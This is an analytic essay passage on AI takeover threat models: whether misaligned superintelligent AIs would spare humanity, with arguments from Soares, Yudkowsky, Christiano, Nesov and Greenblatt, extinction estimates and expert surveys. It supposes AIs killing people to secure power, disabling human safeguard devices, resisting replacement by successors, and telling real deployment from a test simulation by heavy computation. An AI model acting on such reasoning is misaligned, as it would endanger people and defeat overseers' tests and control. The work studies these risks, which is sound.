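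Even a genuine right to recall the AIs in charge could fall out of use if people came to depend on them for advice and skills. To keep the right usable, people would need an independent way to judge how well the AIs were doing.

A radio signal could overtake a probe long after launch, although a ship travelling at the probe's speed could not. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and a probe travelling at 99% of light speed would take about 25,000 years longer than light to reach it. People could therefore decide to recall the probe up to about 25,000 years after launch and still get a message to Andromeda first. But the probe would have to obey the message, and it would need a reliable way to tell who was entitled to speak for humanity.

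OpenAI proposes limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, so that people remain in control. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and other tests. It would let developers pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor their models. Monitoring is already becoming harder. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects newer models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down where researchers can read it.

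A limit on intelligence would also leave AGI's advantages in speed and copying intact. A billion AIs could each stay within any such limit and still be impossible to remove from power. To be able to undo a handover, people would also have to limit how many AIs there were, how fast they ran, and how much of the economy and the armed forces they controlled.

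## Why a superintelligence might spare humans, and why it might not

If people failed to keep such limits, their survival would depend on the decisions of the AIs in charge. Premise 5 is only that those AIs would leave humans little or nothing. AIs with no reason to spare anybody would leave nothing. They would have a reason if they cared about people, if they gained by dealing with them, or if somebody else gave them something in return for keeping people alive.

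### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to humans and has an unrelated goal, which it can further with more matter and energy. He argues that such an AI would kill everyone just by using the Sun, because collectors that took all the Sun's light would freeze Earth.

A common objection is that Earth holds too little energy, compared with the Sun, for the AI to bother with it. Soares replies that the AI can use both. However much energy it already has, he argues, it will also burn the forests if they yield more energy than it takes to harvest them, just as a rich company still collects a small debt if the letter costs less than the debt.

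Soares also thinks the AI would want to remove a potential danger. Humans could never defeat a superintelligence, but people who have built one could build another that might seriously compete with it. He expects killing humans to be easier than watching them forever. Shulman replies that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This motive is therefore weak for an AI that has filled the solar system with its machines, but much stronger for one that has just seized power and has few robots to spare for guarding humans.

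The argument also assumes that the AI always has a use for a little more energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers the hope that AIs will be easygoing and settle for a few gigawatts each. He replies that if a company's AI escaped to live quietly in the woods on one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build hard-working ones to serve it, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wanted. He compares advanced AI to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn because it searches for winning moves, not because it cares about pawns. A version that let its opponents have a pawn or two would be harder to build.

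If an AI is indifferent to humans and gains anything by using Earth, Soares's conclusion follows. But he says this does not show that AI will probably kill everyone, because AIs may not be indifferent. Sparing humans would probably take less than a billionth of what the AIs would ever own, so Christiano concludes that even a very slight preference about humans would matter more than the gain from killing them. A slight dislike would have as much effect as a slight fondness, and he mentions that an AI might also specifically want to turn Earth into a giant data centre.

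### Whether AIs would care a little

A trillionth of the human economy is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people spend far more than this on things such as preserving wild places and respecting gods that most of them don't believe in. He guesses that humanity would devote over a millionth of its resources to helping weak creatures get what they want. AIs could be a thousand times less kind and still spare a billionth of their resources for humans.

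Christiano expects at least that much kindness because he thinks minds acquire their preferences in a messy way. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 separate preferences, each with one chance in 1,000 of including some concern for the people who made it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one preference includes such concern is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training would not remove a concern this slight, because acting on it would take almost none of the AI's resources. The figures are invented, and the chances might not be independent, since a single flaw in training could affect every preference. But the example illustrates why Christiano finds it strange to be confident that an AI would not care at all.

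Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, and they are somewhat kind. Yudkowsky thinks this tells us little about AIs. He lists about ten accidents of human history that made people kind. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours with their neighbours, and they understood other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. An AI would share almost none of this history. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each added some kindness, kindness arises easily, and other accidents would probably produce it in a different history. Developers also train AIs to treat people well, whereas evolution never selected humans for kindness to other species. He concedes that if developers kept training an AI in situations where kindness was a serious handicap, it would eventually stop being kind.

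In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* and the discussion below it, Nesov gives reasons more specific to current technology. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train them to be pleasant to talk to. The first AGIs may not need anything fundamentally different. If those AGIs also delay building superintelligence until they can align it with themselves, it will inherit whatever slight regard they have for humanity. A commenter objects that humans have let species die out and treated indigenous peoples terribly, so learning from humans doesn't guarantee that AIs will treat humans well. Another replies that people spend some of their resources on endangered species and on old things that are no longer useful, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources would be enough to save humanity.

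History fits both comments. People have often destroyed things they cared about slightly, but usually when saving them would have cost much more than a billionth of their income. Colonists wanted the land that indigenous peoples lived on, and that land was a large share of the resources they could reach. Earth would be a large share of an AI's resources only at the very beginning.

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is an analogy with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. To keep Earth alive, a superintelligence would have to leave a gap in its collectors around the Sun, giving up the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he would never miss it. He would have to want to, and being rich gives him no reason to. Yudkowsky insists that the analogy means only this. He was answering people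 who had given up on making AIs care about humans but still expected them to leave Earth alone because the solar system is large.

Yudkowsky is right to reject the argument that AIs would spare humanity just because doing so would take few of their resources. But Christiano gives a separate reason to expect AIs to have some concern for humans, and uses the small amount of resources only to show that a little concern is enough. Nesov adds that philanthropists ignore most requests because there are too many to satisfy. Sending $77 to everyone on Earth would cost Bernard Arnault more than $600 billion. Humanity as a whole is a single, very conspicuous cause, and AIs could easily spare the resources for it. But Nesov admits that needing few resources helps only up to a point, and that humanity must matter to the AIs at least somewhat.

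One of his commenters thinks this makes the small share a fragile outcome, because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. But the range between these is very wide. An AI could keep humans alive with a billionth of its resources, and it would have to care about them 100 million times as much before it devoted a tenth.

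### Whether slight care would be the right kind

Soares accepts that an AI could easily end up caring a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he thinks that getting it to care even slightly about actual people, and to keep caring as it grows smarter and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

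They distinguish between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of those values. An AI that gave human purposes a 10% weight might leave humanity a tenth of the galaxies, but only if it had those purposes right. They argue that getting human values nearly right does not guarantee a nearly good result. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever, and more resources would only produce more repetitions. They do not expect this outcome, since anyone skilled enough to get that close could probably get the remaining values right too.

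The AI's other preferences might also distort its concern for people. Humans who love nature would still, given the power, probably rid it of parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked having humans around might similarly edit them to suit its taste. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" can go badly wrong:

- The AI grants every wish that fits within a small energy budget, and somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
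- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much wiser they become.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
- It copies everyone into a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first to master that world's workings becomes dictator for good.

Christiano thinks this makes helping people sound harder than it is. If humans wanted to help a weaker species that could talk, they would ask what it wanted, and if it hated their plan, they would try something else. This requires only ordinary respect for others' wishes, not a correct theory of what is good for them. He thinks an AI that wanted to help people would be unlikely to do something to them that they considered as bad as death.

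Soares replies that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. Teenagers can hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep and warp humans rather than kill them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suspects that if he thought about kindness for long enough, he would stop giving special consideration to creatures that happen to exist already. An AI might similarly decide that the kindest use of Earth's matter was to make better creatures out of it. Christiano doubts that humans would abandon 99% of their kindness to existing creatures, however long they reflected. Nobody can test this, because humans can't reflect for a million years or rewrite their own minds.

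Christiano has the better argument about whether AIs would care at all. It would be surprising if a mind had no trace of concern for the species that created it and wrote everything it first read. Soares and Yudkowsky are more persuasive about the form this concern might take, although AIs that asked people first would avoid several of the disasters they describe. Premise 5 stands whichever side is right. By Nesov's definition, if AIs edited a population into something present-day people would reject on reflection, that population would not belong to the future of humanity, so humanity would have kept nothing.

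### What people could sell

Soares notes that there are still horses, although far fewer than before the car. Most are alive because people like them. Horses lost their jobs to something that did the work better, and many people hope that an economic principle called comparative advantage would protect humans from the same fate.

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI's factory can produce 100 machine designs or refine 100 tonnes of zinc a day, while a human town can produce one design or refine 10 tonnes. The AI gives up one design for every tonne it refines, but the town gives up only a tenth of a design. If they trade at half a design per tonne, the town can refine 10 tonnes and exchange them for five designs, when it could have made only one itself. The AI gets the zinc for five designs instead of giving up ten to refine it.

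The town, however, occupies land and uses power. Suppose the AI could clear the town and use its land and power to run machines that refine 50 tonnes a day. This would save the AI 50 designs a day, whereas trade saves it five. In general, the AI prefers trade only if

G > R − K,

where G is what it gains from trade, R is what it could produce with the humans' resources, and K is the cost of taking them. Comparative advantage shows that G is above zero. It says nothing about R, because the usual examples take for granted that both parties go on existing with whatever they own. Yudkowsky makes the same point about European settlers, who could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but found that the land was worth more to them than the trade.

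A mature superintelligence would probably gain much more from taking the resources humans use than from trading with humans. It could copy itself as often as it liked, so it would run short of matter and energy, which humans use up, long before it ran short of skilled workers. Soares expects such an AI to take people apart as soon as it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment.

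Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives a more careful defence of exchange. He imagines a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc, cares nothing for the humans who own it, and is too strong for them to punish. If it takes everything, it gets S this year, but the humans then have little reason to produce more, and it gets only s in each later year. If it taxes them moderately, it gets T every year. It also discounts the future, so that a unit of zinc next year is worth only δ units now, with δ between 0 and 1. Taxing is better if

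T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the AI prefers to tax if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough. It would then behave like a sensible autocrat who keeps his subjects productive, and it might accept a fixed tax rate to encourage investment.

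He finds that people would have some protection in harder cases too. If several superintelligences ruled different territories, people could move to the least greedy one, and the fear of losing them would restrain the others. If an AI had only one chance to rob them, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid in advance. In his model, catastrophe occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

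All of this depends on s being smaller than T, meaning that the AI gets less zinc after ruining the humans than it would by taxing them. This holds for a king who burns down his own villages, but it would not hold for an AI that could put its own machines in them. If the machines produced 50 a year, s would be 50, and the AI would prefer to tax only if δ were at least 70/50, or 1.4. Since δ cannot exceed 1, no amount of patience would save the humans. A more patient AI would have even more reason to ruin them, because it would care more about the extra zinc in later years. Thompson's argument relies on comparative advantage to keep human output worth having, so it shares the weakness of comparative advantage. He also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it does, but such an AI might want nothing they could offer.

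Trade could still protect people for a while, because the first AGIs may have few robots and find humans useful for building more. But Nesov's comparison with farm animals suggests that being useful to someone stronger can be worse than being useless. Thompson accepts that his AI might rule as a slave-owner. He expects it to provide food, education and medical care because healthy slaves produce more. It would presumably stop once its machines could produce more than the slaves.

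### Settlements and property

Even if humans had nothing to sell, they might still be able to cause trouble for AIs. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argues that AIs with goals different from ours would probably negotiate with humans instead of fighting them, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. He says rational parties go to war when they are unsure of each other's strength, cannot trust each other to keep a promise, or want something they cannot divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these conditions between humans and AGI.

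In the bargaining model for takeover, AIs that are certain to win give up no more than they would lose by fighting. Suppose people could delay the AIs' expansion by a year before being defeated. The AIs would lose about one part in 5 billion of the endowment, so people could bargain for up to 0.8 of a galaxy out of Nesov's 4 billion. A settlement could therefore give people far more than they need to survive.

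Humans would have to be able to delay the AIs, though. Sabotaging power stations and data centres might work while AIs depended on a few large sites, but even the world's nuclear weapons would do little against AIs that had spread beyond Earth. Sparing humans would also require the AIs to give up a large part of what they owned at the beginning. At the population density of Bangladesh, 8 billion people would occupy about 6 million square kilometres, or 4% of Earth's land, but farming now takes up about a third of Earth's land. Patient AIs would see giving up this land as only a short delay, but AIs in a hurry might consider it too much.

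Barnett may also be too quick to dismiss the usual causes of war. A war leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made beforehand, so it can seem that very intelligent agents would always find the deal. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains the mistake in this. The strategy that is best given what an agent knows at the time can still lead to an outcome that everyone regrets. For example, suppose that an AI would keep 80% of the total after a war. It thinks there is a 90% chance that humans would accept a share of 1% and a 10% chance that they would fight unless they got 5%. If it offers 5%, it keeps 95%. If it offers 1%, it can expect to keep

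0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%.

The AI therefore offers 1%, and one time in ten this leads to a war that an offer of 5% would have prevented. Superintelligence helps avoid such a war only if it lets the AI find out which kind of humans it is dealing with.

Trust is a bigger problem. AIs that keep growing stronger have less to fear each year from breaking their promise, as European colonists had less to fear from breaking treaties once they outnumbered the people they had signed them with. People could demand a safeguard, such as a device that would destroy something the AIs value if people stopped resetting it. But the AIs would have a strong reason to disable the device, and whatever it threatened would become a shrinking share of their wealth.

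Property law might enforce the agreement instead. If there are many AIs, they will need rules about who owns what, and they might hesitate to rob humans because that could set a precedent for the strongest AIs to rob the weaker ones later. This would work best if humans and AIs owned things through the same courts and contracts, so that AIs could not easily cancel human ownership and keep their own. However, the strong have often protected property among themselves while taking it from others. Settlers in America respected one another's deeds to land that they had taken from people whose claims they did not recognise. AIs could exclude humans just as easily, unless a powerful group of AIs would lose by it or cared about people for other reasons.

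### Payment from elsewhere

Somebody other than the humans on Earth might pay for their survival, and in the simplest version the buyers are aliens. An AI could scan every human brain before using the bodies for something else, store the scans, and sell them if it ever met a civilisation that wanted them. Storage would take very little matter, and a single buyer might be enough to make it worthwhile. Soares finds this plausible, and Yudkowsky sometimes mentions it too. Neither takes much comfort from it, since the outcome would depend on what the aliens wanted the scans for. Even if aliens revived copies of people alive today a billion years after their deaths, it is doubtful that those people would have survived in any sense that mattered to them.

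An AI might also spare living humans to make a good impression on other powerful beings. Shulman mentions that AIs would be uncertain how such beings might respond to them. If aliens preferred to deal with civilisations that had not murdered their creators, an AI that killed humanity could lose trade worth much more than Earth.

Acausal trade, a more exotic possibility, is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. Suppose two copies of one computer program manage the two companies that must each pause or race. Neither can contact the other, but each knows that the other will reason in exactly the same way, so both will pause or both will race. Each copy should therefore pause, because the companies do better if both pause than if both race, even though either would do best by racing while the other paused.

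Christiano suggests that humans could survive a misaligned AI through a kind of trade between possible futures. In some futures, people solve alignment and control the galaxies. They could devote some of those galaxies to a misaligned AI's goals, on condition that the AI would have spared people in the futures where it won. The AI would never receive this offer, but it could infer that successful humans would make it.

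If humanity succeeds in one future out of 50 and uses a millionth of its galaxies to reward AIs for sparing humans, the reward is worth one part in 50 million of the endowment to the AI. The AI would lose one part in 60 billion by slowing down for a month to keep humans alive, so it would gain about 1,200 times what it lost. But misaligned AIs could want many different things. If humans had to divide the reward equally among more than about 1,200 kinds of AI, no kind would gain by accepting.

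Soares has a more basic objection, which is that people mistake this sort of reasoning for friendliness. An AI cooperates with its copy because its own choice settles what the copy will do. The same AI would take whatever it could get from a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock's behaviour does not depend on the AI's choice. Soares thinks that people who build an AI they do not understand are like the rock. They cannot tell an AI that would keep a bargain from one that would only appear to, so they would build either, and the AI gains nothing by being honest. People who understood the AI well enough to tell the difference would know enough to build an aligned one, and would not need to bargain.

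Soares also considers a much smaller request, for a single star, which is about one part in 10²² of the endowment. An AI that refused would have to be almost certain that it would gain nothing by being generous. One in 10²² is about the probability of getting heads 73 times in a row. He thinks a superintelligence could be this sure, because it could study how its makers had decided to build it and see that they never checked the right thing.

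This objection works well against a bargain with the people who built the AI, but less well against Christiano's version, in which the people who do the checking have solved alignment and have an aligned superintelligence to help them. They would still need to care enough about people in other possible futures to give up galaxies for them. Soares doubts that they would gain by it, since they could use the same galaxies to create good lives directly. Habryka points out that the scheme is also somewhat circular, because if humanity never had a real chance of solving alignment, there are no successful humans to give up the galaxies.

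Successful humans might instead run simulated worlds in which an AI appears to have defeated humanity, and reward it with real resources if it treats people kindly. An AI that seemed to have just defeated humanity could not be sure that the victory was real. If the reward were worth a millionth of the endowment, the AI would do better to slow down for a month and spare people as long as it put the chance that it was being tested above about one in 60,000. Soares replies that an AI would recognise reality because no simulation could supply as much computing power. For example, it could factor enormous numbers, which takes immense computation even though the answer is easy to check. This test would expose a simulation with limited computing power, but perhaps not one whose owners controlled billions of galaxies. His other reply is harder to answer. Simulators might just as well reward an AI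 for building giant gold obelisks, so the possible rewards cancel out unless the AI has some reason to think that simulators favour kindness.

Christiano also mentions a broader idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who reason alike, and each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. An AI that slightly helped creatures with other goals could then expect distant AIs to slightly help with its own goals. Christiano thinks this alone might make AIs care a tiny bit about anything that matters a great deal to an evolved species. Soares says the idea has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely.

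### How much each reason assumes

The table starts with the reason that assumes least.

| Reason to spare humans | What would have to be true | What humans might keep |
|---|---|---|
| AIs care slightly about people | Their concern is for actual people, in a form people could accept, and lasts | Anything from a shelter to many galaxies |
| Aliens would buy brain scans | Aliens are within reach, want humans, and have something to offer | Copies of their minds, on the aliens' terms |
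| A settlement costs less than a war | People can do real damage, both sides judge the odds well, and the deal outlasts people's power | Up to what a war would cost the AIs |
| Successful humans elsewhere would pay | They exist, can check the AI's choice, and pay enough, and the AI takes the prospect seriously | Whatever the payment covers |
| Human work is worth buying | Nothing AIs could build would make better use of the same matter and energy | A living, for as long as they are useful |

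Selling human work comes last in the table, even though it requires only one assumption, because that assumption nearly contradicts the definition of superintelligence. It is more believable for the first AGIs. A settlement is also more believable with them, since people could still do them some harm. Both reasons weaken as AIs become more capable. Slight care does not have to weaken, and it is the only reason in the table that people can strengthen directly, by training AIs better before losing control of them.

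An AI needs only one good reason to spare humanity, so even doubtful reasons raise the chance of survival somewhat. They do much less to increase humanity's share of the cosmos. An AI that preserves people for a buyer or to pass a test has no motive to give them more than that requires. It would have a reason to be generous only if it cared about people or if they could seriously hurt it.

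## The conditions for a small share, and the odds

An AI that cared slightly about humanity might still kill everyone because it was in a hurry or needed to win a war first. Humans end up with Nesov's small share only if several conditions hold together.

### What has to go right

AIs must have some motive to keep humans alive, whether because they care slightly or because someone offers them something in return, and they must act on it. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, points out that people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. The directors of a shipping company might all agree that a colony of seabirds is worth a few dollars, but if nobody has the job of checking the route for birds, the ships will go straight through. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that AIs would want to save humans but never do it.

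The motive must also concern actual humans. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects that partly successful alignment would nearly always produce something cruder, such as simulated people who take few resources to run and praise the AI's work around the clock. That AI would satisfy its interest in humans without needing living people.

The AIs must be patient enough to accept a delay of about a month while they move people into shelters or build around them. A perfectly patient AI loses 1 part in 60 billion of the endowment this way, but an impatient one also values the rest less because it arrives a month later. Greenblatt thinks slight care for people could fail to protect them if the AI judged the delay to reduce the endowment's value by much more than one part in a million. The reduction would reach one part in a million if the AI valued resources just 0.0012% less for each year it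 had to wait. That is extraordinary patience by human standards, since the value would take about 58,000 years to halve. Somebody who would rather have $100 today than $103 in a year is about 2,500 times as impatient.

However, an AI even this impatient would have little use for other galaxies. Andromeda is 2.5 million years away at the speed of light, so the AI would value a star there at about a ten-trillionth of a star here. It might kill everyone to avoid a month's delay in the solar system and then ignore the rest of the universe. Humanity would then have lost the other galaxies even though the AI never used them. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to make deals with people.

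AIs must also avoid a race in which whoever waits falls behind. Suppose two AIs are each doubling their industry every month. If one stops for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival, and an AI that cares only slightly about people will not accept that loss. Both could agree to wait, but each would need to check that the other was waiting. A few ambitious AIs could start the race. Greenblatt notes that a fast expansion could happen even if most AIs did not want one, unless the AIs agreed to prevent it or fought those responsible.

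Humans must then survive the transfer of power. Suppose killing everyone would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point. That is worth 1% of the endowment to the AI, or 600 million times what it would lose by waiting a month. Slight care for humans would not outweigh that, so their survival would have to be one of the AI's main aims. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning if they left people alive. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people to keep some of them as allies, and a gradual loss of human control would involve no fighting.

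Finally, later AIs must keep caring about humans. They could care much less than the first AIs had to, because a patient civilisation that has already expanded past Earth gives up only one star to keep humans alive, far less than it lost in the first month. But they would have to keep caring for as long as humans existed, and one generation of AIs that didn't care could end humanity.

An AI that cared a great deal about human survival would meet most of these conditions, since it would accept the delay, hold back in a race and avoid a bloody takeover. One that cared only slightly would need favourable circumstances to meet each of them.

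### A pause imposed by AGIs

Any slight care the first AGIs had for humans would be more likely to last if they imposed the pause on superintelligence that Nesov describes in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. They would do so to protect themselves, but humans could benefit because the AGIs would have time to learn how to pass on everything they valued, including this care. Without a pause, superintelligence would emerge from a hurried series of successors, any of which might stop caring about humans.

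The commenter on Nesov's post who thinks AIs might happily defer to smarter successors considers a pause unlikely and expects any AGI worth the name to be "accelerationist". But an AI can have reason to resist being replaced even if it isn't attached to itself. If it expects its successor to want a different outcome, building that successor makes the outcome it wants less likely. The objection is stronger if AIs want wiser minds to decide, and developers may well train them to want this, because a model that clung to its current values would be hard to correct. Even if AGIs did want a pause, each faction would have to trust the others not to continue in secret, just as the companies would. Copies of one model might find this easier than rival companies do, but for Nesov's forecast to hold, the AGIs would also have to restrain reckless humans.

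A pause would also endanger people, because for decades AGIs would be strong enough to fight humans but not certain of winning. That is when they would gain most by killing people. The pause would make it more likely that AIs' care for humans lasts, but also more likely that a violent transfer of power kills everyone before that care could matter. Humans would be safest if they gave up control before any conflict began.

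### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt has put numbers on these conditions. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he sets out his steps clearly enough for others to change them. He assumes that an AI takeover has already happened, meaning that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power without getting it through deals with people that they mostly honor. Humanity counts as extinct if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people who willingly become uploads as alive, but people whom AIs turn into someone very different without their informed consent as dead.

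He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because of impatience, a race or a failure to act on it. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also thinks there is about a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. A motive that large would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The chance that people are safe from industrial expansion then rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.

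That leaves a 28% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people. Greenblatt lowers this to 25%, because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, and puts the chance that expansion kills literally everyone at 15%. He then adds two other dangers:

- **Hostile motives.** AIs might want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, for example because humans were so prominent in training that the AIs developed odd preferences about them. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction.
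- **The takeover itself.** If expansion does not cause extinction, he guesses that the struggle for power has a 5% chance of doing so, and that it kills 25% of people on average.

Adding 15%, 4% and 5% gives 24%. If the dangers are independent, it is more accurate to multiply the chances of escaping each one:

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22.5%.

Both figures are close to the 25% that Greenblatt settles on. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about 51%.

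The least explained step is the one from 25% to 15%. Greenblatt gives no calculation for it, but 15% is also the chance that AIs have no motive at all to spare people, and he says that AIs without one would kill everyone. If we treat the two as the same, we can rerun his estimate for any probability m that a motive exists:

P(extinction) = 1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 1 − 0.91m.

The commenter who expects AIs to settle for simulated admirers puts m at 10–15% at most. They assign about 1% to care learned in training, 1% to trade with humans in other possible futures, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. In the table, only m differs from Greenblatt's figures.

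| Chance of any motive to spare people | Chance of extinction after a takeover | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% (commenter's upper figure) | 86% | 91% |
| 10% (commenter's lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

These results are slightly too high if some AIs would leave Earth alone because they don't want to expand. Even so, nearly all of the disagreement about extinction comes from m.

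The commenter mainly argues that developers would have to do very well to make an AI care about actual humans, and that if they had done that well, there would have been no takeover. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that took over would care a lot about humans, but a weak reason to doubt that it would care slightly. An AI that gave a billionth of its concern to humans would seize power just as readily as one that gave none, so a takeover would be almost no evidence against slight concern. The commenter is more convincing about aliens, who would have to miss humans in particular and not be content with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

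A 1% chance that AI systems learn to care about people in training is hard to defend, because they learn from so much human writing. But 85% for a small motive also looks high, because slight care could take many forms that people would hate. An estimate near 50% would make extinction after a takeover about as likely as not.

Greenblatt thinks that the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction should not much affect what people do, since humans lose the future either way. Premise 5 also depends little on m. The closest thing to an exception is the 30% chance he gives to a large motive. If the AIs gave humans a thousandth of the endowment, humans would have 4 million of Nesov's galaxies but would still have lost 99.9% of the total.

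### Nesov's odds

In the discussion under his post, Nesov gives 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the endowment, and perhaps 1% to worse fates, in which the AIs warp humanity's future into something people would not have wanted on reflection. This leaves 77% for the small share.

These figures can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's, which assume a takeover. Nesov assumes only that AI development stays on its current path and soon leads to AGI, so his 100% also includes futures in which people keep control or hand it over peacefully. Multiplying Greenblatt's 25% by the chance of a takeover gives the overall risk of extinction through takeover, which is 10% for someone who thinks a takeover is 40% likely. The result would match Nesov's figure if a takeover were 80% likely and nothing else about AI could cause extinction.

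They also disagree about what counts as extinction. If a superintelligence let everyone die and rebuilt humanity later, Greenblatt would call that extinction, but Nesov would not. Nesov's 77% may therefore include some futures in which a superintelligence lets everyone now alive die.

Nesov's 2% is the least plausible of the figures. It requires him to be 98% sure both that humans will not keep most of their control and that the AIs in charge will not be generous. Someone 90% sure that humans would lose control would still give them a 10% chance of keeping it, five times Nesov's figure, before adding any chance of generous AIs. The evidence that AIs can escape human control is too weak to justify 98% confidence.

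### What surveys of experts measure

Surveys of AI researchers might offer a check on these guesses. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known ones since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

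AI Impacts asked researchers the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 invitations got a reply, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies.

The question combines the two outcomes that Nesov most wants to separate. He could answer 98%, if he counted extinction, the small share and the worse fates, or 21%, if he decided that a comfortable life on a small share was not a "similarly severe" loss. Someone who gave AI a 21% chance of killing everyone and expected it to be harmless otherwise would also answer 21%.

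Still, a researcher who gives 10% to both outcomes together cannot give the small share more than 10% if they count it as severe disempowerment. Half of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 10% or less, so they either reject Nesov's forecast or do not regard permanent disempowerment in comfort as severe, and the survey does not show which.

Other surveys leave out disempowerment altogether. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of Bloomberg's reporting. A humanity that was rich and safe but permanently powerless would not count as a catastrophe in either survey.

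Well-known individual estimates have the same gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people who give a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade is for extinction only. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reports this figure. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives an estimate of about 50%, also for extinction only, in Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

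| Who | What they estimated | What they assumed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Nothing further | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Nothing further | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Nothing further | Over 10% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction within 300 years | AI takeover | About 25% |
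| Nesov | Extinction | AGI soon, on the current path | 20% |
| Nesov | Small share | AGI soon, on the current path | 77% |

Answers depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, where the organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question. People who attend such events are likely to be more worried than most, and the organisers had added a note about AI development being "unimpeded". Kauk put the original question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered closely around 10%. Since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, the models were probably repeating what people had already published.

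### Whether the middle is too narrow

None of these surveys helps answer the objection, from one of Nesov's commenters, that the small share is a fragile outcome between extinction and shared power. If it is fragile, 77% seems a surprisingly high probability.

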